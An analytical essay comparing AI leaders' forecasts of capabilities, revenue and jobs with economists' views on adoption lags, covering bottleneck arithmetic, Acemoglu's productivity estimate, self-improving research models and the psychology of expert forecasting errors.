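Layoffs at technology companies are also an unreliable test of these forecasts. Meta laid off nearly 8,000 employees in spring 2026 while planning to invest at least $125 billion that year, mostly because of AI. Sophia Velastegui, a former chief AI officer at Microsoft, told Axios that layoffs can help pay for AI and that companies find AI a convenient explanation for any staff cut. A company may therefore lay people off because it is spending heavily on AI, whether or not AI can do their work.

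### Agents and new ideas

In January 2025, Altman said that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said that ChatGPT would do things in the real world that year, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Some companies did put agents to work. Fortune (2025) reported that the bank Capital One was one of many that had embraced them by December, and that it had cut its agent's response time to a fifth after launch. But Newport argues in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that Altman's forecast failed.

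The claim about output matters more, and there is little sign that it came true in 2025, though Altman had written "may" and never said the change was likely. In a later survey, nine in ten executives saw no effect from AI on their firm's productivity. Altman told Commonwealth Bank's chief executive in May 2026 that economic adoption was "still very early" and that companies would need a little longer to work out how to run more efficiently. He said he would be more concerned if people were still asking about productivity gains a year later.

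He was clearly right that AI would produce new ideas, and if anything he understated it. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

Patel gives an older example of a correct capability forecast from which the listener drew the wrong conclusion about impact. In 2023 Amodei told him that in three years it would be hard to distinguish an AI system from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel says this came true, but he had wrongly assumed that such a system would be able to automate large parts of office work.

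### Musk's dates and Hassabis's comparison

Musk is the clearest case of a leader whose capability forecasts were too early. In April 2024 he expected AI to surpass any one human by the end of 2025. In January 2026, 21 months later, he told the World Economic Forum that it might happen by the end of that year, and would happen no later than the end of 2027, so the expected wait was still between one and two years. A month later Amodei, who also has high expectations for the technology, said AI had not reached the level of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", because everyone in Washington would know if it had.

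Musk also moved his date for AI smarter than all of humanity. In December 2024 he said "maybe" 2027 or 2028, and put the probability at nearly 100% for 2030. At the Forum he said it would probably happen by 2030 or 2031.

Musk's statements about work are harder to reconcile. In August 2025 he agreed with a social media user that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. Less than four months later, *Forget the four-day workweek, Elon Musk predicts you won't have to work* (Coacci, 2025) reported him as saying that work would be optional in less than 20 years. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, but someone confident about 2030 would be unlikely to set a deadline as late as 2045.

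In January 2026 Musk also said AI could already do "probably half or more" of the jobs that don't involve physical work (Fortune, 2026). McCrory found no occupation in which Claude handles every task, which counts against this claim. However, his data show what people use Claude for, which may be less than what it can do.

Hassabis's comparison with the Industrial Revolution is too vague to score. Historians often date that revolution from about 1760 to 1840, so a change ten times as fast would take eight years, but he did not say when those years would start. He also did not say whether "ten times bigger" referred to output, living standards or something else.

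Amodei told Patel that the economy might grow by 10% to 20% a year with advanced AI, and worried that Silicon Valley might grow by 50% while growth elsewhere hardly sped up. He didn't attach a year to these figures, which makes them hard to check. They are far above the forecasts of economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, whose median for the late 2040s was 3.5% a year, even assuming rapid AI progress.

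### Forecasts that were too low

Leaders have also underestimated how quickly people would use and pay for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a demonstration, hoping it would help improve its models. Altman writes in *Reflections* that the company had always expected something to set off the AI boom, but was surprised that ChatGPT did. He adds that it had no idea it would need to build a product company, or how much capital that would take. These are recollections, not dated forecasts, but they describe a company unprepared for demand.

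Amodei's guess about Anthropic's revenue is easier to check. In February 2026 he told Patel that he expected the tenfold annual growth of previous years to slow "somewhat" that year. Steady tenfold annual growth from about $10 billion in January would have brought annualised revenue to about $68 billion by the end of October. The actual figure was about $81 billion.

Growth had therefore not slowed by then, and the guess looks too cautious. It could still turn out right, since the company's stock market filing warns of a slowdown. But to reach $100 billion and complete another tenfold year, Anthropic needs to grow by only about 11% a month in November and December, after averaging about 23% a month until then.

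OpenAI's recent sales forecast, described earlier, was too high, so two companies selling similar products erred in opposite directions in the same year. That fits ordinary difficulty in predicting demand better than it fits a shared tendency to expect everything too soon.

### What Anthropic's spending reveals

Amodei says that AI will spread through the economy "fast, but not infinitely fast". He pictures two steep curves, one for what models can do and another, slightly behind it, for how widely companies use them. Individual developers and start-ups take up a new tool many months before a large food company does. There, someone has to convince the leadership to spend $50 million, then explain the decision to managers two levels down and plan the rollout to 3,000 developers. He says large companies are still adopting Anthropic's coding tool much faster than they usually adopt new technology.

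He applied the same reasoning to the most advanced systems he expected. He thought there was about a 50% chance of a "country of geniuses" within one to three years, and a 90% chance within ten. He expected trillions of dollars in revenue to follow within another year or two, or five at most, though he doubted it would take that long. In the slow case he described in most detail, the capability arrives in 2028 and the revenue in 2030.

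This account separates the date a capability arrives from the time it takes to spread, as the identity at the start does, and gives a wide range for that lag. Amodei said he was less sure about adoption than about the technology, so he did not overlook the time adoption takes. But his longest lag, five years, is plausible only for sales. It would be very short for a national productivity surge, which took at least 14 years with steam, electricity and computers.

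Anthropic's cautious purchases of computing power are consistent with these beliefs. Amodei says that buying enough for $1 trillion of annual revenue would mean committing about $5 trillion over five years. Patel found this restraint suspicious and said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing if he expected a country of geniuses. He added that if established companies refused to employ the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI.

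Restraint makes sense at the odds Amodei gave, though Patel's objection would be strong if Amodei were certain about the date. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the capability arrives in time and, if it does, a 50% chance that revenue follows within a year. The huge order would pay off a quarter of the time, and the company would probably go bankrupt otherwise. Even with an 80% chance of success, a leader should not place the order if losing the company would be more than four times as bad as missing the extra profit.

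Anthropic's restraint in its purchases is therefore weak evidence that Amodei privately doubts his public forecasts. He is holding back partly because of the lag, but he also told Patel that Anthropic could go bankrupt if the capability itself arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. The purchases allow for errors in both dates.

Other companies spend more than Anthropic, but that doesn't prove their leaders are more confident. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) compares Anthropic's plan to invest $50 billion in American data centres with the 2026 budgets of Amazon ($200 billion), Alphabet (up to $185 billion) and Meta (up to $135 billion). All three have large profits from other businesses, so they could survive a mistake that would destroy Anthropic. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of not working out the risks they were taking.

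He also argued that the industry is building about as much as his forecast implies. By his rough figures, it was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and the amount was tripling every year. That would give about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, it would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Most of this projected capacity does not exist yet, and companies can still cancel plans if customers don't appear.

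The orders are even weaker evidence about his warning on unemployment, because the capacity he was buying in early 2026 was for 2027 and the warning runs until May 2030. Anthropic's orders in 2028, for use in 2029 and 2030, will be a better guide to whether he still expects AI to do so much of people's work by then.

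## Why do effects lag behind capabilities, and could AI shorten the lag?

Amodei thinks at most five years will pass between the arrival of a "country of geniuses" and trillions of dollars in revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, even if models keep improving quickly. Much of the disagreement is about what causes the lag and whether better AI would remove those causes.

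### Why better models may not be enough

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that methods, applications and adoption move at different speeds. Methods can improve within months, because researchers can test new ideas on computers. Applications take longer when their makers have to learn from real use. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself and correcting its mistakes. Self-driving car companies used a similar cycle to improve their cars, but it took them over two decades, because mistakes on the road can kill people. Adoption depends on how fast people change their habits and how fast organisations change their procedures.

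Benchmarks mostly measure progress in AI methods, not how useful those methods are in practice. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam emphasizes recall of the law, which language models are good at, and omits much of what lawyers do. Drafting court filings is harder to grade than sorting legal requests by subject because it has no single right answer, yet automating it would change the profession far more. A forecaster who extends benchmark trends can therefore predict the next score correctly and still expect the effects on lawyers much too soon.

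Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, offered a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is largely because complex models are hard to check.

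They later clarified their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They also don't predict that capabilities will stall, so evidence for or against their view has to come from what people do with new models, not from how impressive the models are.

They also think AI's social effects are harder to predict than its capabilities. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who published the scenario *What 2026 looks like* in 2021 and later co-wrote *AI 2027*. They call the 2021 scenario's technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society were wrong overall, even in direction. These are his critics' judgments, not a formal score, but Kokotajlo has conceded the point about society.

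### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Even if everyone adopts AI at once, the tasks it can't do will limit the gain. Suppose AI does half of a job ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before. A job that used to take one day now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 days, so it goes 1/0.55 = 1.8 times faster. The general formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is:

**overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

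Here *p* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes that part.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

If AI is already fast but can do only half of a job, making it ten times faster barely speeds up the whole job. Extending it to more of the job helps much more, and the last few tasks matter most. With AI that is 100 times faster than a person, going from none of the work to half only doubles the overall speed, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by more than five. Effects can therefore stay small while AI takes over most of a job, then grow quickly as it takes over the rest.

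Reliability can have a similar effect. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins the result, an AI system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 36% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98% of the time. A test of single steps would show a total improvement of about five percentage points, but a user who once had to check all of the system's work could stop checking almost all of it.

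The rapid phase may never come, because if people must keep doing 10% of the work, the job can go at most ten times faster.

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers have adopted AI quickly and few laws restrict them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It found that AI tools together led developers to save 180% more code changes, but to produce only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a larger contrast for the newest tools, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

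These numbers make sense if programmers spend most of their time on other things. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a review of studies in which coding took up between 9% and 61% of developers' time. Making coding instant would therefore make their work 1.1 to 2.6 times as fast. If 741% more lines means that coding is 8.4 times as fast, releases would rise by 20% to 30% when coding takes up 19% to 26% of working time. The comparison is rough, because more lines don't always mean more progress and releases vary in size.

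Narayanan and Kapoor describe software development as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. AI has taken over much of the execution, but people still decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it. Checking is still necessary, since in one dataset from volunteers, only 44% of the code that AI agents wrote survived into the versions users saved. Code that users accepted with little supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone.

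They argue that better models won't shrink the human layers much. Once AI can make a decision for every company, they reason, that decision no longer gives any company an advantage, so people will move on to harder ones. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a sufficiently capable model could also understand what customers need and find faults in a program. They argue more convincingly that society can choose to keep people responsible through laws and professional norms even when the technology no longer requires it. But that delay would last only as long as people kept choosing it, and companies that compete on cost would have a reason to object.

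### Acemoglu's small number

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* puts the resulting gain in total factor productivity at no more than 0.66% over ten years. The share of affected tasks comes from two other studies, as *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains. About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and automating them would be worthwhile in about 23% of those cases. Dividing 0.66% by the product of these shares gives an average cost saving of about 14.3%, so the calculation is:

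**20% × 23% × 14.3% = 0.66%**

MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. US GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947, so this is roughly four to six months of normal growth. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu says even his productivity estimate may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Savings may be smaller on tasks where the right decision depends on context and success is hard to measure.

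The table shows what happens if newer AI improves each input. The higher values are invented.

| Change | Exposed tasks | Share worth automating | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14.3% | 0.66% |
| AI can do more kinds of task | 40% | 23% | 14.3% | 1.3% |
| AI is cheaper or more reliable | 20% | 50% | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| AI saves more on each task | 20% | 23% | 30% | 1.4% |
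| All three | 40% | 50% | 30% | 6.0% |

Each change alone roughly doubles the gain, and together they multiply it by nine. A gain of 6% over ten years is about 0.6 percentage points a year, close to what Oliner and Sichel credited to information technology in the late 1990s. That would be an important effect, though far from explosive growth.

All three inputs may be out of date. The estimate of exposed tasks dates from 2023, before AI agents could work on a computer for hours. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which often requires a firm to build a special system for each use. A general-purpose model can do many jobs without one. The savings come from experiments in which people used AI as an assistant, and an agent that does the whole task might save more. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with Anthropic's and finds that the difference comes entirely from the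 assumed productivity gain per task.

By mid-2026, workers said AI was saving them 2.2% of their working time. If labour accounts for about 65% of costs, as *AI Economics* assumes, that implies a productivity gain of roughly 1.4%, twice what Acemoglu estimated for a whole decade. But this calculation assumes that workers estimate their savings correctly, use all the time saved to produce more, and use AI that costs almost nothing. METR's first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be, so we can't conclude from these reports alone that Acemoglu's figure is too low.

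Acemoglu's formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific progress, because it only adds up savings on existing tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but omits the most important ones.

### The case for rapid adoption

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that powerful AI will spread slowly. It argues that examples like the sepsis tool belong to an earlier kind of AI. A hospital had to choose such a tool, pay for it and train staff to use it, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The article cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, but a reader pointed out that the survey covered only doctors who already used language models. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had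 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The 12% figure is a better guide to the whole profession at that time.

The AI Futures Project also argues that the boldest adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. This is plausible where a bold company can take customers from a cautious one, as in advertising or software, but less plausible in medicine, where a company can't offer treatment without permission.

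The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces adopting AI quickly, and doesn't require most of the economy to do so. AI companies face little regulation, know their own tools well and can use new models before anyone else. If those models speed up AI research, the companies might build systems capable enough to help remove other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to simplify rules. The AI Futures Project accepts that robots and factories would take longer. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay, so their case for slow adoption doesn't cover the armed forces.

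Patel argues that adoption is slow because AI systems still lack some abilities, and points to the advantages they have over new employees. An AI system can read a company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies can share what they learn. A company can also test a model once and then use many identical copies, but it can't be sure how well each new human employee will do. Yet employers constantly hire people and pay them more than $50 trillion in wages.

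His argument is persuasive about current tools. A company has to reorganise work around what those tools can and can't do, while a competent new employee can learn to fit in. But the argument doesn't establish how fast an AI that could fully replace an employee would spread. Employers already have contracts, insurance and legal rules for human workers, but few equivalents for AI. Copies of an AI also share the same flaws, so a mistake that one human would make could appear in every branch of a bank at once. These problems might delay the adoption of a capable system, though probably by less than the decades that electricity took.

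### When AI does the research

The most extreme forecasts assume that AI will improve itself. A simple model of technological progress shows when that could lead to explosive growth:

**improvement per year = c × R × A^φ**

*A* is the level of technology, *R* is the amount of research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *φ* (phi) is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make new ones harder.

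With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth rate of technology falls unless *φ* is at least 1. But if AI does all the research, better AI means more research effort, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^φ, so it rises if *φ* is positive, stays constant if *φ* is zero and falls if *φ* is negative.

Suppose AI takes 12 months to become twice as capable, and each further doubling takes 30% less time than the last. The next two doublings would take 8.4 and 5.9 months, and AI would pass any level of capability within 40 months, though physical limits would stop it sooner. If each doubling instead took 30% longer than the last, AI would keep improving but more and more slowly, even with no people involved. The outcome depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, which is hard to measure in advance.

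It also depends on automating all of the research work. If people must still do a tenth of it, faster AI can't speed up the research more than tenfold. A fixed supply of computers for experiments would impose a similar limit.

For rapid progress in AI research to make the economy grow explosively, machines would also have to replace people in making goods, including more machines. In the simplest model of this automated economy, the growth rate is the share of output that people reinvest, multiplied by the yearly output per dollar of machines, minus the share of machines that wear out each year. If people reinvest 25% of output, each dollar of machines produces 33 cents a year and 5% of machines wear out annually, the economy grows by about 3% a year. If better technology raises the output per dollar of machines to $1.40, it grows by 30%. In today's economy, there soon aren't enough people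 to work with extra machines. Automating production would remove that limit, but shortages of energy, land or raw materials could replace it.

AI does not yet do all the research, even inside leading companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs OpenAI's models. The overall completion rate was 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), so it doubled in about seven months.

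Narayanan argues that even complete success on such tasks would not produce a sudden jump. He expects people to hand over any work they can specify clearly and keep doing the essential but hard-to-describe work between those tasks. He also warns that researchers who rely on the same few models may end up with similar ideas.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 are consistent with this gap, because a computer can check a proof. But much AI research also has results that a computer can measure, such as how well a new training method works, so it may be easier to automate than most sciences.

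Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-improving AI is the main threat to their view, and write in *AI as Normal Technology* that they are more likely to be wrong if it arrives. In July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* as valid "unless and until" there is such a break with the past. Both authors still doubt that self-improving AI would eliminate the lag, because an AI system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design.

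### Six causes of delay

More capable AI would remove some of these obstacles much more easily than others.

| Cause of delay | Would more capable AI remove it? | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable results | Mostly, because reliability is part of capability | Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but most AI agents' code in one dataset did not survive |
| Old computer systems | Much of the technical work, but not decisions about access | Agents can rewrite old software, but staff still have to change security permissions |
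| Legal approval | Only some of it, such as paperwork | New drugs still need clinical trials, which take years |
| Retraining | Partly, if AI becomes easier to use | Automatic model selection greatly increased ChatGPT users' use of reasoning models |
| Physical investment | Some of it, by improving design and planning | Waymo's fleet is still far smaller than it planned for about 2022 |
| Public resistance | No, and more capable AI could increase it | Voters opposed data centres in nearly all local ballot measures on them |

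A company can remove an obstacle to AI use by improving the product rather than the model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's reasoning models. These models work through a problem before answering, which makes them better at hard questions. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced them, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Their use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically. Users had lacked the knowledge or patience to pick the right model, and with automatic selection they didn't have to learn how.

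Old systems can last much longer when nobody has the authority to replace them. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. AI could help write new software, but officials would still have to pay for the change and switch systems without endangering flights.

AI could shorten some legal delays more than others. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that clinical trials may limit the benefits of AI in medicine, but they ask whether regulators could accept more testing by computer simulation. Better AI could make such simulations more trustworthy, which might indirectly shorten the delay. It can do less about a law that forbids AI from giving legal advice, because legislators could keep the law even if the advice became very good.

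Even quick adoption may bring little benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI often speeds up parts of the work that earlier technology had already made fast. In law and scientific research, competition can also cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce twice as many documents, neither gains an advantage, and the judge has more to read. A forecast that AI would make lawsuits cheaper could then be wrong even if every lawyer used it.

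### Capable but not adopted, or not yet capable?

The clearest way to distinguish these explanations would be to remove the barriers to adoption and see whether AI can do the whole job. An organisation would settle the legal questions, connect the AI to its systems and train its staff, then have the AI do the work in ordinary conditions for several months. If the AI didn't do the work as cheaply and reliably as the people who do it now, it would not yet be capable. If it did, but similar organisations still didn't use it, the delay would be in adoption.

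Researchers can also use the timing of changes to infer what was limiting use. If use jumps when a better model arrives while an organisation's rules and systems stay the same, the old model was probably the limit. If it jumps after the rules change but the model stays the same, the rules were the limit.

OpenAI comes close to meeting the conditions for the first test. Its researchers know the technology and have access to it, and Udinmwen reports that some use up to $23,000 worth of AI agents a day. Cost and reluctance are therefore unlikely to explain why the agents fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The main obstacle is that the agents aren't capable enough, as Patel would expect, and that gap is shrinking quickly. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, so the agents might do worse on the researchers' other work.

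The evidence from ordinary software companies is less clear. Programmers use AI heavily, but the number of releases has risen much less than the amount of code, either because AI can't yet make good product decisions or because companies insist on keeping people in charge. A fair test would let agents decide what to build and release it without human review. If those products did as well as competitors', human control would not be technically necessary.

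Driverless taxis are a better example of capability without adoption. If a city forbids them after they have worked safely on similar streets elsewhere, the delay comes from the ban rather than the technology. But in a city with heavy snow, the cars may still need to improve.

Company demonstrations are usually too poorly documented to answer the question. In May 2026, Google announced that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not said how many attempts it took or what counted as human help. Google also did not report checking whether the agents had copied existing code. Narayanan and colleagues still took the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for a long time without getting stuck.

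Job cuts are an even worse test, because they can come before the capability. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% said their companies had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. If AI proves less useful than these executives expect, their companies will have cut jobs because of a mistaken forecast.

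## Why might closeness to a lab distort forecasts of social change?

Executives who cut jobs before AI can do the work are expecting change too early, a mistake usually attributed to AI insiders. Most of these executives presumably don't run AI labs, so closeness to a lab can't be the only cause of premature forecasts. It may still make them more common, as some evidence from before modern AI suggests.

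In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) studied German and Austrian surveys from the 1990s in which experts forecast new technologies and rated their own knowledge. The more people said they knew, the more optimistic they were. The top experts underestimated how hard it is to put an invention into practice and get people to use it. Experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. The bias towards optimism was stronger for changes to organisations.

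This closely resembles the common view of AI insiders. But Tichy wrote only four years after the Austrian survey, too soon to check its long-range forecasts. The result probably shows mainly that specialists were more optimistic than other experts, which doesn't settle who was right.

Any explanation of the common view has to show why insiders would misjudge the diffusion lag but not the capability. The table shows that several popular explanations fail to do this.

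| Explanation | Predicted error about capabilities | Predicted error about social effects |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders lack information about other organisations | Small | Large, in either direction |
| Insiders generalise from their own workplace | Small | Adoption too early |
| People are too optimistic about their own projects | Too early for the company's own products | None, or too late, for what other people do |
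| Optimists join the field and publish more forecasts | Too early | Too early |
| Leaders gain from bold claims | Too early | Too early, except where caution pays |

### Missing information

AI company employees see unreleased models and fairly smooth trends in test scores, but they have no comparable data on how long a court takes to change a procedure or a hospital takes to approve new software. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, notes that companies keep some of this information secret and that employees never write down much of the rest. Some problems also appear only in use. For example, Waymo's driverless cars began honking at one another in the middle of the night when they crowded into a parking lot reserved for idle vehicles.

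Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" for a related problem, which is that people who know a subject find it hard to judge what others know. *The curse of knowledge when predicting others' knowledge* (2023) found that people became worse at estimating what beginners knew as they studied the facts themselves. Their problem was a lack of good evidence about beginners, rather than an assumption that beginners knew as much as they did. They relied less on their own experience as they learned, and making them rely on it even less didn't improve their estimates. If AI staff have the same problem, giving them data on hospitals will help more than reminding them that hospitals are different from labs.

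Missing information should produce large errors in both directions. The 2025 survey fits this explanation, since respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Managers who knew their own firms' plans also made accurate forecasts of AI adoption. However, AI companies know more about adoption than this explanation suggests, because they can see which customers pay and how much they use the product. They know much less about what happens inside a customer's organisation once it starts using the product.

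### Tetlock's experts

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how much knowledge of a subject helps people forecast. Over two decades he assessed 28,000 predictions by 284 experts about events such as wars, elections and economic collapses, according to Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"*. The experts did far better than a group of undergraduates. But Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that they were no more accurate in their own field than outside it, and that experience didn't help. Expertise increased their confidence more than their accuracy. Tetlock saw no reason to think that distinguished specialists would judge a new situation better than attentive newspaper readers.

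How the experts thought did matter. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. Hedgehogs on AI would include people who derive all its social effects from trends in test scores and people who expect every technology to spread as slowly as electricity did.

Tetlock's results suggest that an AI engineer will forecast employment about as well as a well-read amateur, but with more confidence. METR's trial of programming tools is consistent with this, as machine learning experts and economists overestimated the time saved by almost the same amount. The results give less reason to expect the engineer to do worse than the amateur. One hint of a bias towards early dates comes from the summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, which reports that forecasters generally gave change too high a probability and that experts overestimated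 the chance of rare events more than well-informed amateurs did. In the 2022 tournament, though, forecasters underestimated progress in AI capabilities.

The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (Bet On It) that Philip Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Expertise might help more on easier questions, and predicting next year's benchmark score is arguably an easier question. Tetlock said in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes* (80,000 Hours) that using his book to justify ignoring experts was a "somewhat dangerous misreading". In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), he said political experts are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures, but not at forecasting. AI insiders may likewise be worth consulting about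 what could happen, even if their predictions of when it will happen are unreliable.

### An unusual workplace

AI companies have few old systems to connect AI to, and they are full of skilled people who want to use it. Staff can also ask the model's developers for help when something goes wrong. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code seems to have come true at Anthropic, but an employee who expected a bank to follow a few months later would be generalising from a very unusual company.

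Experts also tend to forget how hard their tools are to learn. OpenSesame, which sells training courses, describes a late-1990s experiment in which Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long someone who had never used a mobile phone would need to learn simple tasks, such as saving a voicemail message. The more expert they were, the more they underestimated the time. An engineer who works with AI agents all day could easily underestimate how long an insurance clerk would need to learn to use them.

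If insiders generalise from their workplace, their forecasts should be right about companies like their own and too early about others. Altman's account of his own error fits this pattern. According to *Je pense que j'avais tort, nous avons tous été trop ambitieux* ("I think I was wrong, we were all too ambitious"), he had expected disruption to come very quickly once the technology reached the level of GPT-4 in 2023. He blamed the economy's inertia, not the technology. But Schwartz (2026) reports in *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'* that Altman also thinks people may be harder to replace than he had expected. Inertia would only delay job losses, but people who are hard to replace might never lose their jobs, so he may have been wrong about more than the timing.

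There is some evidence that technology companies are a poor sample. In October 2026 the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech", according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). Zero is probably too strong, since some firms outside tech report gains, and a year earlier Apollo had mistaken a pause in adoption for a decline. But this explanation depends on the contrast between technology companies and the rest.

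Generalising from companies that use AI heavily does not explain forecasts of mass unemployment. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026) ("Altman admits error, Amodei changes his tune") cites a study of AI spending and hiring at nearly 22,000 American companies. Headcount grew by 10.2% at the heaviest spenders, those that spent more than $30 per employee a month on AI. Growing companies may have more money for AI, so this doesn't show that AI creates jobs. But an insider who generalised from such companies would expect rapid adoption and plenty of hiring. Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs must have had another source, most likely his expectations of what future models will be able to do.

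### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the common mistake of believing your own project will go to plan even though you know most similar projects ran late. People who make this mistake imagine the steps that lead to success and pay little attention to how long such work usually takes.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students who were close to finishing a thesis to predict when they would hand it in (*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, 1994).

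| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Forecast if everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Best estimate | 33.9 |
| Forecast if everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only 11 of the 37 students finished by the date they had given as their best estimate, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. But the forecasts were quite informative, because students who gave later dates generally finished later. Anyone who knew the usual delay could have improved the forecasts by multiplying the predicted times by about 1.6. An insider whose dates are always too early can be useful in the same way if the size of the error is stable.

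The standard remedy is to take an "outside view". PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a planner finding out how long similar past projects took and comparing the new project with them. Buehler and colleagues tried a simpler version with students who had a computer assignment. Those who had to connect their forecast with their own past experience no longer gave dates that were too early on average. Their typical error was just as large, though, because they were now about as likely to guess too late as too early. Starting from the lags seen with electricity or computers could similarly make AI forecasts less biased without making them more accurate, especially since there is little agreement on when those lags began.

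The planning fallacy is about how people predict their own work, but the spread of AI depends mostly on other people. In another experiment, 123 students predicted when someone else would finish the computer assignment. It took 6.8 days on average, while the people doing it had predicted 5.5 and the observers about 8.5. Observers who saw the other person's plans predicted slightly earlier dates than those who saw how long similar work had taken that person before, but both groups were too pessimistic.

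If this result carries over to technology, insiders should be too optimistic about their own products and, if anything, too pessimistic about how fast customers adopt them. This is almost the reverse of the common view. Musk's promise of Tesla robotaxis fits the first prediction, and the underestimates of AI revenue fit the second. The comparison is loose, because a student assignment is due within two weeks, whereas an economy's adoption of AI has no deadline.

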